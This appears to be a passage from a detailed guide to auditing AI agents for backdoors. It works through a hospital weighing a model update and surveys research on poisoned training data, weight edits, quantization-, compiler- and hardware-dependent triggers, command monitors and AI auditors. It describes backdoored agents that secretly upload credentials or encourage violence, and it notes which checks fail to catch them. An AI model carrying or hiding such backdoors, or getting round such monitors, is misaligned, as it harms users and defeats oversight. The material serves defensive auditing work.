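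The clean models in SilentCall remove most of the support for treating a drop in benchmark scores as a sign of a backdoor. Fine-tuning without a backdoor lowered the larger model's TruthfulQA score from 67.0% to 55.3%, and the backdoored version scored 55.6%. The smaller backdoored model scored 3.5 points below its clean counterpart on TruthfulQA, but on XSTest the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones at both sizes. The only large gap between clean and backdoored models is on BBQ, where it is 7.7 points for the larger model and 1.6 for the smaller one. An auditor who rejected models for a drop on TruthfulQA would reject many fine-tuned models that have no backdoor.

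One reason is that these tests did not include the trigger. Another is that they are question-and-answer tests, while the payload is a command that leaves the reply unchanged. Even with the date set to the trigger year, a grader that checked only the answers could miss it.

### Watching the commands

A buyer can watch an agent's commands without access to the model, because the buyer's own software runs them. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier reads only the command and labels it safe, warning or critical, which takes about four milliseconds. If the label is critical, a larger language model, the "judge", also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the command. The conversation matters because some commands, such as one that changes who can open a shared folder, look dangerous alone but are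 fine if the user asked for them.

The test of the monitor used 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were payloads. The classifier labelled every payload critical, but it also labelled 1,116 of the 6,826 legitimate commands critical, a false-positive rate of 16.35%. Adding a judge model with two billion parameters cut that rate to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every payload. The average delay was about half a second per command. It would probably be shorter in ordinary use, because nearly a third of the test commands were malicious and all of those went to the judge.

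A false-positive rate of 1.73% is workable but not negligible. If the hospital's agents issued 10,000 legitimate commands a day, the monitor would stop about 173, and someone would have to review them or let the jobs fail.

The perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor reliably catches one payload, because all 3,181 payloads were the same command placed in different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for this reason. The command was not in the classifier's training data, but the training labels counted credential theft as critical, so the classifier had learned to flag commands of this type. Even so, one legitimate command scored higher for danger than the payload did (0.9975 versus 0.9969 out of 1).

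The judge can also make detection worse. A smaller judge, with 0.8 billion weights, approved two payloads that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about cloud-storage credentials, and the judge classed the upload as part of the task.

Payloads that look less like theft are harder to stop. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei built a backdoored agent that fetches stored information about the user and sends it out through calls disguised as ordinary information retrieval. Pallakonda and colleagues report that two guardrail tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the attack.

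The monitor's more basic drawback is that it would be little help to the hospital in deciding whether to accept version 2. Malicious commands are very rare before the trigger year, so a month without alerts would reveal very little about the checkpoint.

### Sampling at high temperature

An auditor who can run the model and choose its settings can try to bring the payload out early. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the *temperature* T determines how the software uses those probabilities. At T = 1 it draws from them as they are. At other temperatures above zero, it first changes each probability pᵢ to

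pᵢ^(1/T) / [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …]

If one token is 10,000 times less likely than another at T = 1, it is only 100 times less likely at T = 2, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio. Unlikely outputs therefore appear much more often at high temperatures. A backdoored model has learned the payload and may still give it a small probability when the trigger is absent. The clean model has never encountered the payload, so sampling at a high temperature won't bring it out.

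On ordinary requests without the trigger, the six backdoored models leaked the payload at these rates:

| Temperature | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% to 2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1% to 4.1% | 0% |

The clean models never leaked in 12,000 trials at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0, so with 95% confidence their true leak rate is below 0.025%. Pallakonda and colleagues propose flagging any model that leaks in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at temperature 2.0. The backdoored model that leaked least did so in 62 of 3,000 trials, or 2.07%.

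These rates make for a cheap test. If the model leaks on 3% of prompts, the chance of seeing the payload at least once in 100 prompts is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At the lowest leak rate in the table, an auditor would need about 145 prompts, compared with about 3 million to reach the same probability with the one-in-a-million trigger in the previous section. The number is lower because the auditor no longer has to find the trigger.

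The formula treats the prompts as independent, which is somewhat optimistic. In one of the larger models, the leak rate at temperature 2.0 averaged 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs of 1,000 prompts, about three times what independent draws would produce. It is safer to use a few hundred prompts instead of the bare minimum, and to spread them over several runs with different random seeds.

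Recognising the payload is a bigger difficulty. The researchers knew its text and searched the outputs for it. An auditor who doesn't know it has to read through commands sampled at high temperature, which also makes the model produce more mistakes. The monitor's classifier might help to sort them, although Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested it with high-temperature sampling on other payloads. Judging by its false-positive rate, if 100 prompts produced one command each, it would flag about 16 harmless commands and three payloads, and probably more harmless ones at high temperature. One person could read these in a few minutes, and three uploads to the same unfamiliar address ought to stand out.

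Sampling only at high temperature would be unwise. The earlier *Sleeper Cell* study found that leaks were most common between temperatures 0 and 0.3, peaking at 2.2%. But it used only about 100 test requests, so that peak is roughly two leaks. SilentCall's much larger samples are better evidence that leaks are more common at high temperature. Still, running a few hundred prompts at ordinary settings takes little compute. Ordinary settings are also better for testing a suspected trigger, because high temperature disrupts the payload as well as the rest of the output. At temperature 2.0, one model's attack success rate fell to 58%.

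### Comparing the weights with a clean twin

The most demanding detector needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and a clean model trained with the suspect's recipe. All fine-tuning changes weights, so the auditor checks whether the suspect's weights have moved further from the original's than the clean model's have.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured the movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard way of comparing two collections of numbers. For one matrix of weights, let F(x) be the share of weights that are no greater than x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two models' shares:

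D = max over x of |F_suspect(x) − F_original(x)|

If, in a given matrix, 50.0% of the original model's weights and 50.5% of the suspect model's weights are at or below zero, the gap at zero is 0.005. D is the largest such gap across all values of x, and the researchers took the largest D among all the matrices they measured.

For the smaller size, this drift was 0.0030 in the clean model and 0.0067 in the backdoored one, a ratio of 2.20. For the larger size, it was 0.0280 and 0.0410, a ratio of 1.46. Part of the difference came from longer training, since the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25 at an equal number of training steps.

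At equal training length, the larger backdoored model would fall below the proposed cut-off of 1.3 and pass. The researchers therefore add a second check, which compares activations on 500 ordinary prompts and has a cut-off of 1.15. On this check, the larger model's ratio is 1.20 and the smaller one's is 1.04, so each size fails one of the two checks. But the activation figures come from the fully trained models, so longer training may also explain part of the 1.20.

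The experiment had only one clean model per size, so it is unknown how much two honest fine-tunes would differ. If a second clean model had drifted 1.3 times as far as the first, the cut-off would be useless. The experiment also lacked a clean model trained on an equally new but harmless behaviour. The backdoored models had an extra behaviour to learn, and an honest developer who taught a model an extra skill might produce the same excess drift.

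A large model repository could run this comparison if it knew the training recipe for version 2, but the hospital could not, because it would have to ask the developer for the recipe and a dishonest developer could lie. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that a model's documentation can misstate the recipe, but have not tested how large a mismatch the method tolerates.

### Other payloads and other triggers

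All these results come from one payload, one trigger and two sizes of one model family. *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's study, shows that similar attacks work in coding agents, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes backdoors in both web-browsing and tool-calling agents. The detection rates from SilentCall may not carry over to these other settings.

The payload was easy for a defender to recognise because it was a separate command with an obvious purpose. In the earlier coding assistant example, the security hole is part of the program the user asked for, so a monitor that looks for suspicious commands may have nothing to flag. Sampling at high temperature might still produce the hole, but only a careful code reviewer would recognise it, and models without backdoors write insecure code too.

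The date was also a convenient trigger. An auditor who reran ten of the ordinary requests with the system date moved forward a few years would almost certainly have found this backdoor. But Pallakonda and colleagues point out that their method could use a region, an account or a topic as the trigger instead. They suggest an evaluation that varies the context, the tools and the temperature, and tests more heavily wherever the model's behaviour begins to shift. Nobody has yet worked out how to build one, and an auditor with a limited budget has to choose which of those conditions to vary first.

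## Deciding what the audit must cover

The developer trains, tests and publishes a checkpoint called version 2, but the hospital may run something slightly different. To save memory, it may download a republisher's smaller copy and load it with software that adapts the model to a particular chip. Somebody could add a backdoor at any of these steps as well as during training.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the whole process, from collecting data to running the finished model, and marks 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 points where a defender could look for one. It concludes that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the step where the attacker inserts them. The hospital can't examine all 24 points, so it needs to know what evidence each insertion route leaves and whether it can obtain that evidence.

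### Training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

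Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data. If the other documents were about as long, an auditor reading at random would need to read about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. A computer search for repeated phrases is more practical because the poisoned documents all share a phrase, but many harmless documents share phrases too. Pages of gibberish would stand out among the results, but program code that looks sound and contains a security hole might not.

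Automatic filters may not help much either. *Malice in Agentland* tested four off-the-shelf guardrail models on poisoned agent training data, and they weren't good enough at spotting the poisoned examples to rely on. In its tool-calling experiments, 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the data) produced an attack success rate of 97%, while 40 had no effect. The study also considers an attacker who tampers with the environment where a developer records its agents at work, so the bad examples arrive through the normal collection process. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer collected the data as well as what is in it.

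A dishonest developer can defeat a data audit much more simply, by handing over the dataset without the 250 documents. The remaining 99.99984% would look normal. Training data is useful for detecting a backdoor introduced by an outsider or a careless employee, but it is weak evidence about a backdoor planted by the company unless something such as a reliable training log shows that the checkpoint was trained on that dataset.

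Souly and colleagues tested only simple payloads, and not whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. This weakening is somewhat reassuring about strangers who poison web pages, but less so about a developer, who can add the poisoned examples at the last stage of training.

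### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poisoned data. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely made the model comply, so an auditor can test phrases very similar to the trigger and see nothing unusual.

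For coding agents, the most detailed measurements come from *Kerkoporta*, by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned two public models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to run an attacker's command when the material an agent reads contains a trigger. In tests on five public code repositories, the final versions had attack success rates of 96.2% and 83.8%. Without the trigger, the payload never appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and training data, and appeared in 5% of trials in the other.

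The table compares the original models with the final backdoored ones on two coding benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model and test | Original | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.3 |

The hospital's one-point rule would reject both models. Rejecting the smaller one would be mostly luck, because with 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 2.2 points at this score level. The larger model's seven-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it shrinks to 1.3 points when tasks that timed out are excluded. Syros and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by roughly five points, so a buyer who saw the larger model's drop could attribute it to harmless fine-tuning.

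The agent's software mattered as much as the model. In one experiment, the backdoor depended on a particular tool in Claude Code, a program that runs coding agents. With the tool present, the trigger worked in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. When the researchers removed the tool or switched to different agent software, the trigger never worked. Testers often remove tools to keep evaluations simple, and Syros and colleagues themselves cut about 40 tools to a handful for their benchmarks. An auditor who did the same could unknowingly remove part of the trigger.

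This backdoor did leave evidence in the models' written reasoning. The researchers had trained the models to acknowledge the trigger there before issuing the command, so a buyer who logs the reasoning might catch an attack as it happens. The log would not help the buyer find the backdoor before the trigger appears.

The hospital also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Further training on ordinary coding tasks left the attack success rates in *Kerkoporta* almost unchanged. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the buyer's fine-tuning, which earlier research had treated as a defence. If the hospital fine-tunes version 2 on its own records, the result is a new checkpoint that needs its own audit.

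### Edits to the finished weights

Microsoft's Lazarus technique needs no retraining, so it leaves no poisoned examples to find. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up each layer. They chose neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary inputs, like the unused units in the photograph classifier described earlier. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for terminal work, they edited seven neurons in a layer of more than 12,000.

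On that model, the edited neurons produced the payload in at least 98.6% of triggered test cases and in none of the more than 2,000 cases without the trigger. These figures come from checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so they don't show how often a freely acting agent would complete the attack. Results varied more on the other two models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the payload appeared in only 51% of triggered cases when the edit was fitted to very few examples.

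Benchmark scores gave little sign of the edits. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions solved 37 each. On a 2026 mathematics contest, the original scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%. The drop on Terminal-Bench is 4.5 percentage points, which exceeds the hospital's margin. But with only 88 tasks the standard error is more than five points, so the same rule would often reject an honest update.

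The weights are more informative, because a Lazarus edit changes a few of them a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes nearly all of them a little. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. This applies to models built in-house too, since an attacker could make the edit after compromising an account, a development pipeline or a storage system. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

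Zeng and colleagues also tried to find the edits without a clean copy for comparison. Their best detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. They then gave two AI models up to two hours to inspect each of 217 checkpoints:

| Auditor | Edited: flagged | Edited: called clean | Clean: flagged | Clean: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
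| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

The remaining audits ended without a decision. GPT-6 Astra never called any checkpoint clean, whether edited or honest, so its audits would not help the hospital decide to accept one. Opus 5.5 gave the hospital usable answers but called 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints clean. All 114 contained the same kind of edit, and the detector may do worse on other kinds.

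Comparing a model with the original gives stronger evidence, but only if the attacker did not supply the original. Auditors can therefore detect a republisher's edit this way far more easily than an edit the developer made to version 2 before publishing it.

Such edits no longer need much expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to plant backdoors in five models that read images, three of which screen pictures for unsafe content. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights in the screening models. Each completed job cost less than $30, and those on the screening models took under two and a half hours. A change to the image too faint for people to notice made the screening models rate as safe at least 93% of the pictures they would otherwise have blocked. Scores on ordinary images moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to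 1. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the agents' attempts. The hospital therefore can't safely assume that a small, unknown republisher lacks the skill to tamper with a model.

In the same study, an AI agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every edited model and no clean ones. This looks much better than the results in the table above, but Dabholkar and colleagues had only seven finished backdoored models, and the agents that made the edits weren't told to hide them from such an audit. The Lazarus test covered far more checkpoints and is probably the better guide to what an AI auditor would miss.

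### Converted copies

Zeng and colleagues point out that users often download a quantized copy, a fine-tuned version or a merge of several models from a public hub instead of running the checkpoint that the developer published. A quantized copy may store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Whoever makes the copy can also edit the weights, and its hash will differ from the original's even if they changed nothing else.

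A conversion can also activate a backdoor that is already in the model. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that stay dormant at full precision and become active after quantization. An auditor who tested only the full-precision original could miss such a backdoor even after trying the right trigger.

Quantization can also remove a backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues converted six of their edited models to 8 and 4 bits and tested each copy on 50 inputs. One version of ShieldGemma 2, an image screener, kept its backdoor in both formats, with an attack success rate of 100%. In one version of QwenGuard, another screener, the backdoor disappeared at 4 bits, while 98% of the verdicts on ordinary images still matched those of an unedited 4-bit copy. An auditor who tested only that copy would have missed the backdoor in the full-precision model, where the trigger always worked.

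Most of the other edited models became much worse at their ordinary job after conversion. The 8-bit copies of QwenGuard, for example, gave malformed answers to nearly every clean input. The unedited models converted without this trouble, so the damage came from the edits. An auditor with the weights could therefore add a low-effort check by converting the suspect model and its relatives in the same way and looking more closely if only the suspect breaks. Six edited models are too few to show how often this would work, and it would have missed the backdoor that survived in ShieldGemma 2.

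The hospital can avoid some of this by downloading the developer's original and quantizing it with a tool from a source it trusts, so that no republisher has a chance to change the weights. It still has to test the quantized copy, because a backdoor in the original may behave differently after quantization.

### Compilers and hardware

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. In 2022 Clifford and colleagues built one that added a backdoor during the translation. They demonstrated the attack, called ImpNet, on models that classify images and text. It had a 100% success rate and left outputs on clean inputs unchanged.

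A model with the ImpNet backdoor can have clean weights and training data, so inspecting them would not reveal it. Black-box testing is also unlikely to find it, because the text trigger never appears in Wikipedia, and an auditor who knew the trigger's general style would still have about four million possibilities to try. The evidence is in the compiled program, where it is hard to recognise. Possible attackers include a republisher that distributes compiled models, a company that supplies the compiler, and a contributor who slips code into somebody else's compiler. ImpNet is older than today's AI agents, but organisations still rely on compilers to run their models.

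The same model weights can behave differently on different hardware. In November 2026, the security company CertiK published a demonstration in which an agent received the same friendly greeting on two machines. It opened the Calculator app on a Mac but only replied politely on an Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that the weight files had matching hashes and that the model contained no check for the device's name.

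The cause was a difference in how the two systems handle extremely small numbers. When CertiK doubled 4,096 of them on each machine, the Mac always returned zero and the A100 always returned the correct answer. Such differences are normally harmless, but CertiK had trained the model so that this one determined whether the agent issued a command. The hardware was part of the trigger, so testing on the A100 alone would have missed the backdoor.

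CertiK showed this with one pair of machines. Ordinary models also give slightly different answers on different hardware, so a change of wording between two machines is no reason for alarm. But if the agent runs an unrequested command on only one of them, the auditor should find out why.

### What to put in the scope

An audit should test the same weights that the hospital will use, in the same format and on the same software and hardware. The software includes the compiler, the chat template, and the agent program with all its tools. If the hospital plans to run a 4-bit copy on its own Nvidia machines with access to patient records, a report on the full-precision model in the developer's data centre covers a different system.

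The hospital can follow this rule without fully auditing every combination. It can choose one, keep it fixed, and spend most of its audit budget on it. If it later changes the format, the agent's tools or the chips, it can repeat a smaller set of tests, but it should plan a fuller audit if the weights change. This is much harder with an online service, because the provider controls all of these parts and may change them without telling anyone. The audit then describes the service only as it was on the days of the test.

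The package needs a separate check for conventional malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as a first line of defence against malicious code in model files, but a backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, with no code for a scanner to find.

The hospital can easily remove most of a republisher's opportunities to plant a backdoor by making its own converted copy of the model, getting the compiler from a trusted source and testing on its own machines. Most of the audit budget should go to the remaining routes, through which the developer itself shapes the weights, including tampered random numbers at the start of training.

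| Route | Who could use it | What differs from an honest release | Which audit could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer, employee, or outsider who poisons a source | A few hundred documents among millions | Search of the complete dataset, if the developer supplies it |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, employee or republisher | Some training examples, and small changes across most weights | Review of the examples, comparison with a clean twin, or behavioural tests with the real agent software |
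| Direct editing of weights | Anyone who can change the file before the buyer gets it | Large changes to a few weights | White-box comparison with a trusted original, or a weaker search for unusual neurons |
| Random initialisation | Developer or employee | The starting numbers, with clean data and an honest training script | Records of how the developer chose those numbers; inspecting the finished model may not be enough |
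| Smaller numerical format | Republisher, or a developer who expects buyers to convert | Edited weights in the copy, or a backdoor that depends on the format | Tests of the exact copy in use, and comparison with a copy the buyer made |
| Compiler | Compiler supplier or contributor, or whoever distributes a compiled model | The compiled program, while the weights stay the same | Review of the compiler and the compiled program |
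| Hardware-dependent behaviour | Whoever trains or edits the weights | Weights that react to a chip's handling of tiny numbers | Behavioural tests on the machines the buyer will use |

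## Testing behaviour beyond the published tests

Once the hospital has decided which weights, software and machines to test, it has to choose the test inputs. Every black-box method relies on some assumption about the trigger. For example, the private test set described earlier can expose a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the hospital's own traffic.

### Changing the circumstances

An auditor can repeat the same requests while changing the date, the language, the user's stated identity, the available tools or the length of the preceding conversation. Changing the date would have exposed the date-triggered agent. This method finds a backdoor only if the auditor changes the right circumstance and tries a value that activates the backdoor. For example, testing with a date two years ahead won't expose a backdoor set to activate in three years.

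Suppose the hospital wants to try five dates, four languages, six kinds of user, two sets of tools and three conversation lengths. Starting from its normal setting and changing one thing at a time takes 15 further settings, while trying every combination takes 5 × 4 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 720. If the trigger needs two circumstances together, such as a certain date and an administrator's account, changing one thing at a time will miss it. But as few as 30 well-chosen settings can cover every pair of circumstances. Sending 20 requests in each setting takes 600 runs, which most buyers can afford. These runs could still miss a trigger that needs three circumstances.

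Auditors can search more systematically for trigger words because a model's vocabulary is finite. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The method needs only the model's outputs, but about 3.6 million of them per model.

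The researchers also had advantages that a buyer would lack. They made sure the trigger was on the list, put each candidate in the position where the trigger worked, and knew which bad behaviour to look for. If the trigger were two unrelated tokens, the list would grow to 576 million pairs. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost any token. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

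An auditor is more likely to hit a trigger by accident if it covers a whole subject. In one model that Hughes and colleagues tested, a backdoor tied to one US president also responded to phrases naming two others, in up to 97% of trials. An auditor who tried the names of several politicians would have had a good chance of noticing the backdoor, even without naming the right president.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, an earlier competition, shows how hard it is to recover the exact trigger. The organisers gave entrants the weights of language models that each contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants also received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of those outputs, and had to find the remaining triggers. The organisers measured *recall*, here the similarity in wording between the guesses and the real triggers, from 0 to 1. *Trojan Detection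 in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences in a similar style. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14 and the best run at 0.167.

In that best run, the guessed inputs reproduced the harmful outputs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987, even though they hardly resembled the real triggers. This is useful to a buyer, who can expose the payload without finding the real trigger. But it also makes the result harder to interpret. Many models without backdoors also produce harmful outputs if someone searches hard enough for an input that causes them, so a successful search doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

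### Comparing whole answers with version 1

The hospital has already compared the two versions' marks on each question. It can also compare their full answers, which may differ in ways the marks don't show. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and another step condensed each group into a statement such as "version 2 uses more tables". The researchers then checked these statements on 500 new prompts.

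The method found undocumented changes between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also correctly described a model trained on risky financial advice as giving harmful advice, although this behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the new prompts.

The comparison failed to reveal that one model had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. It showed only that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to the shared prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably go undetected for the same reason, because the comparison works only if the trigger occurs in those prompts.

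Comparing the two versions while changing the circumstances should work better. Versions 1 and 2 will differ in many innocent ways at any date. If only version 2 starts issuing extra commands when the date is moved to 2030, the ordinary update is a much less likely explanation. This still assumes that version 1 is clean, because if the developer put the same backdoor in both versions, they will change together.

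### Asking the model about itself

An auditor can ask the model whether it has a hidden purpose. With enough control over the software, the auditor can also *prefill* the answer by writing its first words, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue. Both methods work only if the backdoor affects how the model describes itself even when the trigger is absent.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with hidden preferences, which they had trained on examples that looked like ordinary short answers. One version always favoured Ronald Reagan, and the other favoured a religion when the prompt mentioned a particular politician. The researchers asked each model about its loyalties and favourite things, and GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed suspicious. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged something, in per cent.

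| Hidden preference | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Clean Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Needs a trigger | 20 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 10 |

The questions worked well for detecting the permanent preference, though with a 30% false-positive rate. They were much less useful for explaining the problem. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma-3, and never for the other two models.

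When the backdoor had a trigger, the judge flagged three of the four models about as rarely as the clean one. Draganov and colleagues fairly conclude that questioning doesn't reliably reveal such backdoors, but the result for Gemma-3 deserves more attention. It is the only model in the table with a clean counterpart, and the judge flagged it eight times as often as that counterpart. An auditor who saw both rates would have had reason to keep looking, although none of the explanations mentioned the politician or the religion.

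Prefilling answers worked less well. When the preference needed a trigger, the judge flagged 50% of cases for Gemma-3 and 10% for OLMo-2, compared with 40% for the clean model. The two GPT models didn't support prefilling, and online services commonly don't, so the hospital may need to run the checkpoint itself to use this method.

Another inexpensive test sends each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) hoped that this would make the text drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning. They ran 20 chains of up to ten steps on each of six backdoored models. Only 23 of the 120 chains exposed a payload, but those 23 included chains from five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed a payload in only one of 120 cases.

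These were easy targets, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. The payloads were labels that named the type of attack, so the researchers could search for them by keyword. Many of the triggers were requests for login details, and one of the 20 opening prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The method produced two false alarms on clean models, but stopping after four steps removed both without losing a detection. It needs no more than 200 queries per model, so it is worth trying on a fine-tuned model from an unknown republisher, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model is clean.

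### Automated auditors

A person can hold only a limited number of conversations with a model, so researchers now use other models to conduct audits. Anthropic, which develops Claude, released the best-known tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a short instruction, such as to find out what the model is hiding. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the tools in a multi-turn conversation, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Finding a backdoor this way depends on the auditor including the trigger in one of its scenarios, either by luck or because the instruction was relevant to the trigger.

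Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish can run the tests with the system prompt and agent software the model uses in deployment. This could matter a great deal for a backdoor like the one in the coding agents described earlier, which never worked without a particular tool. Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

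Petri did little to distinguish the clean model from the models with a triggered preference in Phantom Transfer. Its default score for how much a transcript needs attention, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.4 for the clean model and between 6.2 and 7.8 for the others. Instructing Petri to look specifically for backdoors didn't distinguish them either.

The best evidence that such audits can succeed comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right, and ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool set.

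With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Three additional tools raised this considerably. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs, and the investigator read what came back:

- *Text completion* (58.0%) removes the chat format and asks the model to continue a piece of raw text.
- *User sampling* (53.2%) asks the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
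- *Prefilling* (51.6%) supplies the first words of many different answers.

The three techniques did better than chat only when the helper supplied the inputs. When the investigator had to come up with its own, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, produced the most encouraging result for backdoors. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally, so the user's employer was in effect the trigger. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model. With user sampling, however, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator didn't have to guess the trigger. The investigator then posed as staff from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model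 and 14 of 16 of another.

When the investigator could read summaries of 50 Petri conversations, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It got better at finding a tendency to agree with users' mistakes (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but worse at finding a concealed concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). With the summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own, and often used them to follow up Petri's suggestions. An auditor who uses both methods should probably run them separately, then compare the findings.

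The 58% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the hospital's own chance of success. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation without a trigger. The investigator also knew that every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model.

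### A secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a backdoor whose trigger no list of words would cover. They trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to serve one politician. When a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

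In test conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician without the extremism, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

The researchers then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knows that these can include secret loyalties. Level 3 adds what kind of user activates the loyalty, level 4 instead adds whom it benefits, and level 5 adds both.

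At each level they used five fixed techniques: direct questions, a prefilled answer, a prefilled private "scratchpad", raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. They ran ten prompts per technique three times each, which gave 30 completions for every combination of model, level and technique. The table adds up the five techniques, so each entry is out of 150.

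| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hidden objectives exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: secret loyalties exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: the activating condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: the beneficiary | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5: both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

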